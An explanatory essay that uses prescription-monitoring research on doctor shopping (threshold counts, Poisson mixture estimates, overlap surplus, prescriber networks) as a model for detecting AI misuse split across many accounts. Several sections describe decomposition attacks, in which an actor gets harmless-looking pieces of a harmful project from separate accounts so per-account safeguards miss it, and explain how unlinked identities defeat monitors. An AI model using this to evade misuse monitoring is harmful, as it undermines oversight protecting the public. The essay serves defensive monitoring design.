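# Doctor-shopping detection as a model for finding AI misuse split across many accounts

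## What are doctor shopping and the splitting of misuse among AI accounts?

Doctor shopping means obtaining controlled drugs from several prescribers who do not know about one another. For example, a patient who already has a month's supply of an opioid painkiller from one doctor gets more from a second and a third without telling any of them about the others, and ends up with far more than any one of them intended. Governments have built databases that bring together prescriptions for controlled drugs, and health researchers have developed ways to identify doctor shoppers among a very large number of ordinary patients.

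Someone who wants an AI system's help with a harmful project can similarly ask for one part of the work through one account and the next part through another. Such a project is a split campaign, and no single account need look dangerous. It is an open question whether the methods that find patients who doctor-shop would also find these accounts. The answer depends largely on how identifiable the users are, since a pharmacy record carries a patient's name, while an AI account may be anonymous, cheap and easy to replace.

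### What a prescriber can and cannot see

A controlled drug is one whose supply the law restricts because people misuse it or become dependent on it. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces these restrictions. The DEA's *Controlled Substance Schedules* sorts the substances into five groups, called schedules, by accepted medical use, potential for abuse and likelihood of causing dependence. Schedule II contains the most tightly restricted drugs that a doctor may still prescribe, including oxycodone and morphine.

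Getting one of these drugs legally takes a prescriber, usually a doctor or nurse practitioner, who writes the prescription, and a pharmacist who dispenses it. *Detecting Anomalous Networks of Opioid Prescribers and Dispensers in Prescription Drug Data* (Rosman and Neill, 2023) notes that both must approve. Even so, each may have little information. The prescriber has an examination, the practice's own notes and the patient's account of the symptoms. Pain and anxiety are hard to measure, so the prescriber relies heavily on the patient's account. None of these sources shows whether another doctor wrote the same prescription two days earlier.

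*Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* (Soeiro, Lacroix and colleagues, 2021) reviews two decades of French work on doctor shopping. It describes the practice as getting overlapping prescriptions for the same drug from several prescribers, which add up to a higher dose than any one of them prescribed. Nobody manages the total, so the risk of overdose rises, and some of the surplus may supply the black market. Interviews are a poor way to measure doctor shopping, because patients hide it and prescribers may never realise they were deceived. The researchers therefore use insurance claims, which record what pharmacies dispensed whether or not anyone noticed a pattern.

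Many people with several prescribers are doing nothing wrong. A general practitioner may refer a patient to a specialist, who takes over the prescription. Cancer and palliative care often involve several doctors. Other patients change doctor because the surgery's hours are awkward or they have lost confidence in a diagnosis. Any detection method has to leave these people alone and still catch those who are doctor shopping.

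### How a prescription monitoring programme works

A prescription monitoring programme is a government database of dispensed controlled drugs that can be searched by patient. It is meant to show prescribers dispensing that a single visit would not reveal. The usual abbreviation, PDMP, comes from the American name, "prescription drug monitoring program".

The process starts at the pharmacy counter. When a patient collects a controlled drug, the pharmacy makes a record of the sale. In the Kansas data that Rosman and Neill studied, each record held the dates on which the prescriber wrote the prescription and the pharmacy filled it, the drug, its strength and quantity, the number of days it should last, the method of payment, and identifiers for the patient, the prescriber and the pharmacy. (The researchers received anonymised identifiers.)

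The pharmacy then sends the record to the state. PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Administrators’ Orientation Guide* (2024), from a federally funded centre that advises the state programmes, explains that most pharmacies upload in batches, for example sending all of one day's sales the next day. Only Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Utah collect some or all sales in real time. Elsewhere, if a patient visits two pharmacies in one afternoon, the first sale may not be in the database by the second visit. Software checks each record for faults such as a blank surname or an impossible date of birth, and many programmes reject a whole file if more than 10 per cent of its records have fatal errors.

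The programme then joins the records by patient, and everything else depends on this step. Evidence that two records belong to the same person, or that two AI accounts have the same owner, is called linkage. Soeiro and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that a database identify each patient and health professional consistently over time and across regions. The French national system does this for almost all of the country's 67 million inhabitants.

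Finally, the prescriber looks the patient up, either by entering the patient's details in a web portal or through medical-records software that sends the query automatically. The report lists the patient's earlier prescriptions from all prescribers. It may also include an alert for a multiple provider episode, which means the patient has used at least a set number of prescribers and pharmacies within a set period. The prescriber still has to read the report and decide what to do.

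Automation has greatly increased the number of look-ups. Oregon PDMP's *1st Quarter 2026 Report* (2026) counts about 7.7 million automated queries by healthcare providers in three months, compared with about 81,000 through the web portal. Those providers viewed about one million reports in the same period, which suggests that nobody opened the results of most automated queries.

### From paper forms to 54 databases

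New York made the first attempt at prescription monitoring in 1918. Doctors had to write larger prescriptions for heroin, cocaine, morphine, opium and codeine on numbered state forms, and pharmacies had to send a copy to the health department within 24 hours. The state repealed the law after three years. California's programme dates from 1939 and is the oldest in continuous operation. According to PDMP TTAC, it and its early successors used forms in two or three copies. The pharmacist posted one copy to the state, where staff entered the details by hand. These programmes covered only Schedule II drugs, and pharmacies had 30 days to report.

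Patients and civil libertarians worried about such files, and a challenge to New York's second programme, which followed a 1972 law, reached the US Supreme Court. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) the Court held that the state could collect the information without violating patients' constitutional rights. In 1990 Oklahoma required pharmacies to transmit their data electronically, which removed the cost of printing forms and typing them in. In 1995 Nevada became the first state to collect data on Schedules II to V. The wider coverage mattered because, as administrators elsewhere already knew, people who wanted drugs to misuse or sell had moved to unmonitored schedules in states that monitored only Schedule II.

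The opioid crisis caused prescription monitoring programmes to spread from some states to the whole country. *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking*, a study of the programmes' effects on domestic violence, reports that US opioid prescriptions rose from 76 million in 1991 to 250 million in 2010, and that doctor shopping helped make prescribing on that scale possible. According to PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities* (2024), 16 programmes began between 1939 and 1999, 24 in the next decade and 14 since 2010. Laws requiring prescribers to check the database also spread, from five states in 2010 to all fifty and the District of Columbia.

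Missouri was the last state to start a statewide prescription drug monitoring programme, which began operating on 13 December 2023, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2025). There are now 54 programmes, one for each state plus the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. The 52 that answered a data request for Drug Threat Analysis Group's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program (PDMP) Data 2010* (2025) cover 99 per cent of the US population.

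That is close to complete coverage, but the records sit in 54 separate databases. Fifty-three of them share data with at least some others, though none shares with all the rest, and Missouri's statute forbids sharing. These gaps have affected federal rules. In January 2025 the DEA proposed that certain doctors who prescribe controlled drugs by video to patients they have never met should check PDMPs nationwide. The final rule, DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), drops the idea as impracticable. From January 2027 these doctors must instead check the PDMPs of the patient's state, their own state, any state with a reciprocal agreement with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient could fill the prescription.

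### AI accounts and the checks on them

An AI account is a registration that lets somebody use a company's models. It typically includes a login, a contact address, a history of requests, and perhaps a payment card. Some accounts belong to people who type into a chat window. Others let a customer's software send requests directly, and such an account may relay questions from thousands of people the AI company never deals with.

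An actor is the person or organisation behind an account. An actor may hold many accounts, and several actors may share one. A reseller relay, a service that passes its customers' requests to an AI company through accounts it controls, may hold many accounts that each serve many customers. Computer security researchers have long studied the gap between accounts and actors in their work on defences against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) builds partly on this work to study how far AI services can defend themselves when they cannot link their users' identities.

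A company can check what an account is doing at several levels. A request check looks at one message, and often at the answer too. The model's training to refuse certain requests works at this level, as does a classifier, a smaller program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which sets out a common test for misuse-monitoring systems, uses the term "direct harm" for what a request check should find, where a single message is enough to realise a harmful intent. A conversation check reads the whole exchange, because a user can spread an objective over many turns. An account check covers the account's history across conversations, and the company may respond to the results by warning the user, restricting the account or closing it.

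All of these are per-account safeguards. They check a request, a conversation or an account without looking at other accounts, so they miss a campaign split across several.

Suppose a harmful project needs three pieces of work, A, B and C, each of which also has ordinary uses. An actor gets A through one account, B through a second and C through a third, then combines them where the company cannot see. No single request breaks a rule, because, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* puts it, "the harm appears only in the composition". Many other people ask for A with no interest in B or C. A request from one of them is a matched benign request, meaning an innocent request for the same help that the split campaign needs.

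| Check | What it can see if one account asks for A, B and C | What it can see if three accounts ask for one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| Request check | One piece at a time | One piece at a time |
| Conversation check | All three, if they come up in one conversation | One piece |
| Account check | All three | One piece |
| Cross-account monitor | All three | All three, if it groups the right accounts |

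The cross-account monitor in the last row is a system that evaluates requests from different accounts together. It is an AI company's closest equivalent to a PDMP.

Refusing A outright would stop the project, but it would also turn away everyone else who wanted A. Flagging the actor when the first piece goes out is not much use either, because at that point the actor looks like all the others. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore gives no reward for a flag that comes too early. It also describes a problem that pharmacies do not have, at least to the same degree. A PDMP works from a published list of drugs, but the set of harmful intentions is "unknowable in advance", so nobody can give an AI monitor a complete list of what to look for.

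### The common structure, and the terms for detecting it

In both settings, each check covers only one part, and the harm comes from the parts combined. A doctor approves a reasonable dose, and a per-account safeguard passes a reasonable request. Doses of one drug can be added up in milligrams, but A, B and C may have nothing in common except that somebody needs all three. The doctors also work in separate practices, while a single AI company may be answering all three accounts and storing their histories on its own servers.

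Doctor shopping and the splitting of AI misuse across accounts are similar enough that the comparison is worth testing, but it should be treated as a hypothesis until then. No known work develops the comparison at length.

An account cluster is a set of accounts that a detector has grouped as probably related. The grouping is a guess that one actor is behind them, and it can be wrong. Many of the methods for linking split activity use networks. A two-mode network joins two kinds of thing, such as patients and prescribers, or accounts and payment cards. An analyst can turn it into a projection, a network of one kind of thing, by joining any two patients who share a prescriber or any two accounts that share a card. Community detection algorithms then search such a network for groups whose members are more densely connected to each other than would be expected by chance.

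A simpler method, the outlier flag, marks a person or account whose measured behaviour is extreme for the population, such as a patient with far more prescribers than almost anyone else. This works when the individual stands out. Networks are also useful because, as Rosman and Neill note, people engaged in something illicit may not look suspicious until an investigator links them.

Any of these methods can be judged by its recall, which is the share of true cases it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to split campaigns. A detector that finds 80 of them has a recall of 80 per cent. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 innocent accounts, it raises 999 false alarms, and only about 7 per cent of the accounts it flags belong to split campaigns. The share is this low, despite the high recall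 and low false positive rate, because so few of the accounts were guilty.

Recall is also the harder of the two to estimate, because it depends on the number of missed cases. Doctor shopping has no standard definition or agreed reference method, so Soeiro and colleagues conclude that the usual statistical validation is impossible. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as whether the drugs their method ranks highest are the ones pharmacologists already know to be prone to abuse.

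## How do prescription records reveal patients who use many prescribers?

The simplest method is to count how many prescribers and pharmacies each patient uses, and to flag as an outlier anyone whose counts are high enough to qualify as a "multiple provider episode." The apparent amount of doctor shopping depends heavily on the thresholds chosen to define an episode.

### Counting against a fixed threshold

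*Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"* (McDonald and Carlson, 2013) collected several earlier estimates from American records, which fill the first five rows below. The last row comes from *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop* (Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues, 2020), which used California's PDMP.

| Records | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2006 | 3 prescribers and 3 pharmacies in a year | 1.6% of Schedule II opioid patients |
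| Massachusetts, 2006 | 5 prescribers and 5 pharmacies in a year | 0.2% of Schedule II opioid patients |
| California, 2007 | Same drug from 2 prescribers and 2 pharmacies in any 30 days | 12.8% of opioid prescriptions |
| US pharmacy sample, 2008 | Overlapping prescriptions from different prescribers in any 30 days | 13.1% of opioid patients |
| US pharmacy sample, 2008 | Overlapping prescriptions from different prescribers, filled at 3 pharmacies | 0.3% of opioid patients |
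| California, 2008–2015 | 6 prescribers in any 6 months | 1.3% of opioid patients |

The two Massachusetts rows describe the same patients in the same year. Raising the threshold from three to five cut the number of people flagged from about 9,000 to 1,149, and their share of Schedule II opioid prescriptions from 7.7 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Delcher, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Defining “Doctor Shopping” with Dispensing Data*, give the figure in between: 2,748 patients at four prescribers and four pharmacies. The single step from four to five therefore removes more than half of them. (The review labels these counts as Californian, but the study it cites used Massachusetts records, and the five-and-five count is identical.)

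California's 2007 rule was much broader, requiring only one episode in a year. McDonald and Carlson point out that this would include patients who saw two doctors in the same practice. The same Californian researchers compared patients who had two to five prescribers in a year with patients who had only one. They found no evidence that the first group was more likely to be abusing opioids, which suggests that a threshold based on prescribers alone should be higher than five.

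Researchers have not settled on a rule since. Delcher and colleagues reviewed 95 American studies published between 2003 and 2020 and found 72 distinct combinations of prescribers, pharmacies and time period, not counting differences in which drugs the studies covered. The time periods ranged from one week to four years. The most common rule was four prescribers and four pharmacies, but it accounted for only 18 of 148 thresholds, and those 18 were divided among periods of three, six and twelve months. *Exploring Opioid Prescription Patterns and Overdose Rates in South Carolina (2017–2021)* still uses this rule, over a period of a year, and calls it widely accepted.

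Many states rely on this measure, but there is little evidence that it identifies drug misuse. Only three of the 95 studies tried to check whether the people flagged were misusing drugs. One trained a model to reproduce pharmacists' judgements about which patients needed action. The other two, one using insurance claims and the other a survey, found little association between doctor shopping and opioid abuse or misuse.

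Schneberk and colleagues adapted the rule California's PDMP uses to send safety alerts, keeping the part about prescribers and dropping the part about pharmacies. They applied it to a 10 per cent random sample of the state's records, which covered about 3 million patients and 18 million opioid prescriptions. The rule identified 37,333 patients, or 1.3 per cent. This share is not comparable with a figure for a single year, because patients were counted if they met the rule even once in eight years.

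Following patients for that long also showed that doctor shopping is usually intermittent. On average, the flagged patients met the definition for 395 days and did not meet it for 907. Fewer than one in ten met it for their whole time in the database. The flagged patients still got more than half of their opioids, measured by strength, from one main prescriber.

The researchers also built a comparison group of 298,493 patients who had received at least six prescriptions in six months, and so could have used six prescribers, but had not. In their heaviest 90 days, 33 per cent of the doctor-shopping group and 18 per cent of the comparison group averaged more than 100 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent a day. The doctor shoppers were at higher risk individually, but the comparison group was eight times larger. With a lower cut-off of 20 milligrams a day, a monitor that looked only for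 doctor shopping would miss the seven in eight high-risk patients in the two groups who did not spread their requests across many prescribers.

### Estimating the number of doctor shoppers without a threshold

McDonald and Carlson tried to avoid choosing a cut-off. They assumed that opioid patients came from several populations with different habits, and used a statistical model to estimate the number of populations and the number of patients in each.

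The data came from IMS Health, a company that collects pharmacy records, and covered 146.1 million opioid prescriptions filled in 2008 at about 37,000 pharmacies, or 76 per cent of US retail pharmacies. Before handing the records over, the company encrypted each patient's first name, last name, date of birth, sex, address and insurance number. An algorithm then compared the encrypted details and grouped the records that probably belonged to the same person. The resulting dataset contained 48.4 million patients and 907,782 prescribers, all unnamed.

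A quarter of pharmacies were missing from the data, so the researchers weighted the patients to represent the whole country. They then selected everyone who had bought an opioid in the first 60 days of the year, a weighted total of 19 million people, and counted how many different prescribers each used in the remaining ten months. Of these patients, 43 per cent used none, 31 per cent used one, 14 per cent used two, and about 0.4 per cent used ten or more.

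The number of prescribers a patient sees in a given period depends partly on chance. Suppose two patients have the same habits, but one visits a new doctor on 30 December and the other on 2 January. The first ends the year with one more prescriber than the second only because of timing. The Poisson distribution is the standard way to describe this kind of variation. It assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a patient averages $\lambda$ new prescribers in ten months, the probability of seeing exactly $n$ in that time is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n/n!$.

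McDonald and Carlson first tried one Poisson distribution for everybody, letting the average vary with age, sex and method of payment. It predicted that about 19,000 patients would have more than five prescribers. The real number was 359,000. Luck could not explain so many high counts, so they let the population be a mixture of three groups:

$$P(N=n)=\pi_1\frac{e^{-\lambda_1}\lambda_1^{\,n}}{n!}+\pi_2\frac{e^{-\lambda_2}\lambda_2^{\,n}}{n!}+\pi_3\frac{e^{-\lambda_3}\lambda_3^{\,n}}{n!},\qquad \pi_1+\pi_2+\pi_3=1$$

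Here $N$ is the number of prescribers a patient used, each $\lambda$ is the average for one group, and each $\pi$ is the probability that a patient belongs to that group before anyone looks at the count. Software finds the values of $\lambda$ and $\pi$ that make the observed counts most likely. Three groups matched the data closely, and adding more did not improve the fit. The averages for adults are below, and "cash" means the patient paid cash at least once.

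| Group | Insured: average prescribers | Insured: share of patients | Cash: average prescribers | Cash: share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.71 | 84.4% | 0.86 | 81.9% |
| Middle | 2.75 | 15.0% | 3.90 | 17.0% |
| Extreme | 7.62 | 0.6% | 14.86 | 1.1% |

The groups overlap. A patient from the middle group may have an unusually busy year, and one from the extreme group an unusually quiet one. So the model does not sort patients into groups. It takes the number of prescribers a patient actually used and works out the probability that the patient came from the extreme group:

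$$P(\text{extreme}\mid N=n)=\frac{\pi_3\,e^{-\lambda_3}\lambda_3^{\,n}}{\pi_1\,e^{-\lambda_1}\lambda_1^{\,n}+\pi_2\,e^{-\lambda_2}\lambda_2^{\,n}+\pi_3\,e^{-\lambda_3}\lambda_3^{\,n}}$$

In one example from the paper, the data included 372 women born in 1972 who never paid cash and who saw exactly seven prescribers. After weighting, they represented 437 women nationally. Each had a 0.47 probability of belonging to the extreme group, so the researchers estimated that 0.47 × 437, or about 205, of these women were in it. They could not tell which 205, because the model's data were the same for all of them.

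With the averages for insured adults, the formula gives a patient with five prescribers about a 5 per cent chance of belonging to the extreme group, rising to 28 per cent with seven prescribers and 89 per cent with ten. The women in the example have a higher probability than the average insured adult with seven prescribers, presumably because membership of the group is most common at around their age. A threshold of seven would count every patient with seven prescribers as a member, despite the 28 per cent average, while a threshold of eight would count none of them. McDonald and Carlson found that any fixed cut-off would misclassify many patients, and that no cut-off would make the false positives and false negatives cancel out.

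Adding up the probabilities for all 19 million patients put about 135,000 of them, or 0.7 per cent, in an extreme group. They averaged 32 opioid prescriptions from 10 prescribers, and a few saw more than 200 prescribers. The group bought 1.9 per cent of all opioid prescriptions and 4 per cent of all opioids by weight, enough to give each member the equivalent of 109 milligrams of morphine every day of the year.

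### What the count cannot show

McDonald and Carlson presumed that the people in the extreme group were doctor shoppers, but said they could not identify individual shoppers from prescription records alone. Their data contained no diagnoses and no information about why a patient had gone to so many doctors or what those doctors knew. They therefore described the number of prescribers as a signal of the probability of doctor shopping. Diagnoses might not have helped much, because a doctor shopper describes false symptoms, so each prescription comes with a diagnosis that looks legitimate.

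The records do offer some indirect evidence of doctor shopping. The group's daily dose was very high, and membership was most common between the ages of 26 and 35, when people are also most likely to report using prescription drugs non-medically. But a high dose also fits severe pain or badly coordinated care, which the researchers point out is dangerous in its own right.

The Poisson distribution requires events to be independent, but two prescriptions are not independent if a family doctor prescribes a few days' supply and refers the patient to a specialist who prescribes more. Patients also differ in ways that age, sex and payment do not capture. Both spread the counts more widely than the model predicts, which may inflate its estimate of the extreme group, so the researchers call their estimates approximate upper bounds. A close fit with three groups also does not prove that there are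 three kinds of patient, since a continuous range of habits could produce similar counts.

Other errors push the estimate down. The data left out hospitals and pain clinics that dispensed drugs directly. More importantly, the matching algorithm did not link the records of patients who used aliases. Someone who gave one pharmacy a false name and date of birth was counted as two patients, each with only some of the prescribers. McDonald and Carlson thought this was probably rare in the half of US states that required strong identification before a pharmacy could dispense opioids, but they did not know how common it was in the rest. The "upper bound" therefore accounts only for errors in the model, not for those in the matching.

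For an insured adult who uses 12 prescribers under one name, the formula gives a probability of about 98 per cent of belonging to the extreme group. If the same visits are recorded under three names with four prescribers each, the probability for each name is about 1.5 per cent, only because the records are no longer linked. When AI accounts lack reliable identities, a monitor has this linkage problem from the start.

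Schneberk and colleagues had the same problem in California, where one patient's prescriptions may not be linked if they carry different names, addresses or dates of birth. That patient is then counted as several people, each of whom looks like a lighter user. State law limits these errors by requiring patients to establish their identity before a pharmacy gives them a controlled drug.

They also found signs of the opposite mistake, in which merging different people's records creates a false outlier rather than splitting one person's records and hiding a real one. About 0.04 per cent of patient identifiers were linked to implausibly large amounts of opioids, possibly because drug rehabilitation centres had obtained all their patients' medication under one patient's name. Similarly, a teaching hospital might use one doctor's identifier for all its unlicensed trainees. An AI account that relays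 many customers' requests could mislead a monitor in the same way.

### Measuring the surplus

Counting prescribers also ignores timing. A patient who moves house three times and has four doctors in succession gets the same count as one who visits four doctors in the same week. The French method that Soeiro and colleagues describe deals with this by looking for overlapping prescriptions.

For each patient and prescriber, it finds the first and last time a pharmacy dispensed the drug, and treats the interval as the period when that patient was under that prescriber's care. If there is too long a gap between two dispensings, the period stops and a new one starts later, so that a different doctor who fills the gap does not count as an overlap. When the periods of two or more prescribers do overlap, the method calculates the quantity obtained by doctor shopping as

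$$Q_d-\frac{Q_d}{n}$$

where $Q_d$ is the total quantity dispensed and $n$ is the number of overlapping periods. For example, if a patient gets 90 tablets while under the care of three prescribers at once, the method assumes that one prescriber would have provided 30 and counts the other 60 as doctor shopping.

The subtraction counts one prescriber's worth of treatment as legitimate, since many people with overlapping prescriptions really are ill. Patients who look for a second doctor because the first is giving them too little pain relief will also tend to have a smaller surplus than someone collecting full doses from several doctors. But dividing the total equally among prescribers is a convention. If one of the three doctors was properly treating severe pain with 70 tablets and the others added ten each, the true surplus would be 20, not 60.

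Some evidence suggests that overlapping prescriptions are a better sign of danger than the number of prescribers or pharmacies a patient uses. Soeiro and colleagues cite an American study of nine definitions of pharmacy shopping, in which patients with overlapping prescriptions had more overdoses than patients who used several pharmacies without overlap. In a Japanese study of benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, consecutive overlapping prescriptions most accurately identified patients with questionable quantities. But 13.1 per cent of patients in the 2008 American sample had overlapping prescriptions in at least one 30-day period, so a brief overlap is too common to be suspicious by itself. The French calculation depends on how much extra medicine the overlap produced.

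Because the result is a quantity, analysts can total it by drug as well as by patient. In a study of 3,259 people taking buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid dependence, in south-eastern France in 1999 and 2000, doctor shopping accounted for 18.7 per cent of the amount dispensed. A group of 8.5 per cent of the patients obtained nearly half of the doctor-shopped amount. Among benzodiazepines in south-western France in 2003, the share obtained by doctor shopping was highest for one strength of flunitrazepam, at 42.8 per cent, followed by one strength of diazepam, at 3.2 per cent.

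Another example is the antidepressant tianeptine. Before 2005, its official French product information said it had no potential for abuse, although the first reports of abuse were already appearing. In 2005 it had the highest rate of doctor shopping among antidepressants, at 2 per cent of the amount dispensed, close to the rates for some benzodiazepines known to be abused. This finding, together with reports from other sources, led France to regulate it more strictly.

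The French team has since applied the approach to 214 drugs across the whole country for 2010, 2015 and 2019, in *Systematic assessment of non-medical use of prescription drugs using doctor-shopping indicators* (Soeiro, Pradel and colleagues, 2023).

### Prevalence since 2016

In the United States, every recent series shows a steep fall in doctor shopping. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Consistently Low Percentage of Medicare Enrollees Receiving Medication* (2023) gives national figures based on an unchanged definition. It covers the prescription-drug part of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Excluding those with cancer or in hospice care, it counts patients who averaged more than 120 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent a day over some 90-day period, received opioids for at least 90 days in the year, and used at least four prescribers and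 four pharmacies.

The number of patients who met this definition fell from 22,308 in 2016 to 4,346 in 2019 and 1,626 in 2022, a drop of 93 per cent in six years. Some of the drop came from lower doses, because the number of patients above the dose limit also fell, from 501,008 to 176,021. But the proportion of those high-dose patients who used four prescribers and four pharmacies also fell, from about 4.5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The claims do not include prescriptions that patients paid for in cash, so the count would miss anyone who switched to cash.

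State databases do include cash sales, and they also show a decline in patients using many prescribers. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Controlled Substance Monitoring Database* (2025) reports that 79 per cent fewer patients visited five prescribers and five pharmacies within 90 days in 2024 than in 2017. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health reports that the yearly rate of multiple provider episodes fell from 14.3 per 1,000 patients in 2013 to 3.4 in 2021.

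The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *MA Prescription Monitoring Program County-Level Data* (2024) reports that 162 people, or 0.8 per 1,000 patients, reached its threshold in the first three months of 2024. This rate is lower than the earlier Massachusetts figures but not comparable with them, because they cover twelve months and so give patients far more time to reach a threshold. The department warns that rates are comparable only if the threshold, the period and the drugs are all the same.

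The same caution applies to international estimates, which vary widely. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites studies that put doctor shoppers at 1 to 7.5 per cent of opioid patients, measured over periods from 90 days to two years. In a series that counts doctor shoppers by one rule throughout, the American decline is too large to dismiss. It is unclear how much of that decline monitoring caused, since doctors were also prescribing fewer opioids.

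As doctor shopping becomes rarer, a smaller share of the patients a rule flags are doctor shoppers. If a rule flags 80 per cent of doctor shoppers and 0.1 per cent of other patients, 89 per cent of its flags are correct when one patient in 100 is doctor shopping, but only 44 per cent are when one in 1,000 is. Delcher and colleagues found no research suggesting that anyone adjusts the thresholds for this.

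The reviewers also cite a figure from Florida, where the PDMP's criteria picked out 684 patients but doctors or police received reports about only 63. They infer that many of the 684 were false positives, probably identified when staff went through the records by hand. Nobody independently established how many of the other 621 were doctor shopping, so the figure is not a direct measurement of false positives.

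## What does network analysis add to counting prescribers?

A patient who has seen four specialists at a teaching hospital has the same prescriber count as one who has seen four doctors who also supply an unusual number of heavy opioid users. Network analysis can tell these patients apart because it uses data on which prescribers a patient visits and who else visits them. Some studies have found that this information helps predict high doses and overdoses even among patients with the same number of prescribers. But none of the studies below measured how many individual doctor shoppers a network method would catch, or how many innocent patients it would flag.

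### A network of five patients

Suppose five patients get opioids from four prescribers, called W, X, Y and Z. Drawing a line from each patient to each of their prescribers gives a two-mode network with nine lines.

In the projection onto patients, each tie has a weight equal to the number of prescribers that the two patients share. If $b_{ik}$ is 1 when patient $i$ sees prescriber $k$ and 0 otherwise, the weight of the tie between patients $i$ and $j$ is

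$$w_{ij}=\sum_k b_{ik}\,b_{jk}$$

Patients 4 and 5 share both Y and Z, so their tie has a weight of 2. The other ties all have a weight of 1. (The last column is explained below.)

| Patient | Prescribers | Tied to (weight) | Total tie weight | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 2 (1), 3 (1) | 2 | 0.173 |
| 2 | W | 1 (1), 3 (1) | 2 | 0.173 |
| 3 | W, X | 1 (1), 2 (1), 4 (1) | 3 | 0.246 |
| 4 | X, Y, Z | 3 (1), 5 (2) | 3 | 0.241 |
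| 5 | Y, Z | 4 (2) | 2 | 0.167 |

The projection onto prescribers works the same way, except that the weights count shared patients. W and X share patient 3, so their tie has a weight of 1. X shares only patient 4 with Y and with Z, so each of those ties also has a weight of 1. Y and Z share patients 4 and 5, so their tie has a weight of 2. Patients 1 and 2 don't affect this network because each has only one prescriber.

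Projection simplifies a network but loses information. Patients 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle because they all see W. Three different prescribers, each shared by a different pair, would produce the same triangle.

Community detection needs a way to score one grouping of the patients against another. The usual score is modularity, which measures how much more of the tie weight falls inside the groups than chance would put there:

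$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij}-\frac{s_i s_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is the total weight of patient $i$'s ties, $m$ is the total weight of all ties in the network, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if patients $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term $s_i s_j/2m$ is the expected weight of the tie between them if ties were rearranged at random while each patient's total stayed the same.

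In the example, the best grouping puts patients 1, 2 and 3 together and patients 4 and 5 together. The larger group contains 3 of the 6 units of tie weight, or 50 per cent, compared with 34 per cent expected by chance. The smaller group contains 33 per cent, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Adding the two differences gives a modularity of 0.32. Putting everyone in a single group gives a score of zero. Real networks have too many groupings to try them all, so algorithms start with small groups and keep making changes that raise the score.

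PageRank scores individuals instead of groups. It was originally a way to rank web pages by importance, and its formula is

$$PR(i)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}}{s_j}\,PR(j)$$

where $N$ is the number of patients and $d$ is usually 0.85. Imagine somebody wandering around the network. At each step they have an 85 per cent chance of following a tie from the current patient, with heavier ties more likely, and a 15 per cent chance of jumping to a patient picked at random. A patient's PageRank is the share of time the wanderer spends there in the long run. It is high for patients with strong ties to other patients who also have a high PageRank.

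Patient 3 has a slightly higher PageRank than patient 4, despite having fewer prescribers. Patients 1 and 2, with one prescriber each, have higher PageRanks than patient 5, who has two. PageRank clearly captures information that the prescriber count does not, but here it is hardly evidence against patient 1, who stands out only for sharing a doctor with two other patients.

### Communities of prescribers in Kentucky

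Nagarajan and Talbert (2018), in *Network Abstractions of Prescription Patterns in a Medicaid Population*, built a network that linked prescribers who shared patients. They used prescriptions from September 2011 for Kentucky patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They chose a single month because few patients should need drugs in the same schedule from several prescribers in that time. Even so, the network for Schedule III, which then included the common painkiller hydrocodone, had 2,654 ties among 4,862 prescribers. Some joined prescribers in distant parts of the state.

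They then asked whether the prescribers formed communities, and compared the real network with 99 random ones. In each random network every prescriber had the same number of ties as in reality, but to different partners. The researchers did not use modularity. They used partition density, which groups the ties instead of the prescribers, so that one prescriber can belong to several communities. If $m_o$ is the real network's score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random networks' scores, then

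$$S=\frac{|m_o-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

$S$ is the number of standard deviations between the real network and a typical random one. The researchers treated anything above 2 as a real difference. They found an $S$ of about 15 for Schedule II, 86 for Schedule III and 36 for Schedule IV.

These numbers show that the ties were not random, but they are a poor measure of how strongly the prescribers clustered. In a larger network, chance variations tend to average out, which makes $\sigma$ smaller and $S$ larger. The three networks had 113, 1,613 and 879 prescribers, and the larger networks had higher $S$ values. Nagarajan and Talbert suggest that Schedule II had the lowest value because doctors were more cautious with those drugs. That may be true, but network size alone could produce the same order.

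Projection itself also creates some clustering. Patient 4 in the example alone joined X, Y and Z into a triangle, and a patient with five prescribers would create ten ties among them. Random networks that preserve only each prescriber's number of ties will break up most of these clusters, so part of the difference could appear even if patients chose their doctors at random. A fairer comparison would shuffle the original links between patients and prescribers before projecting.

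The follow-up, *Variations in Schedule III prescription patterns in a Medicaid population* (Nagarajan, Talbert and colleagues, 2021), looked at the effect of a Kentucky law, passed in April 2012, that required prescribers to consult the state's PDMP when prescribing controlled drugs. The study compared September 2011 with September 2012, leaving out prescribers who shared no patients.

| Schedule III, Kentucky Medicaid | September 2011 | September 2012 |
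|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 45,566 | 44,285 |
| Prescribers sharing at least one patient | 2,200 | 1,696 |
| Ties between prescribers | 2,533 | 1,561 |
| $S$ | 82.6 | 48.8 |

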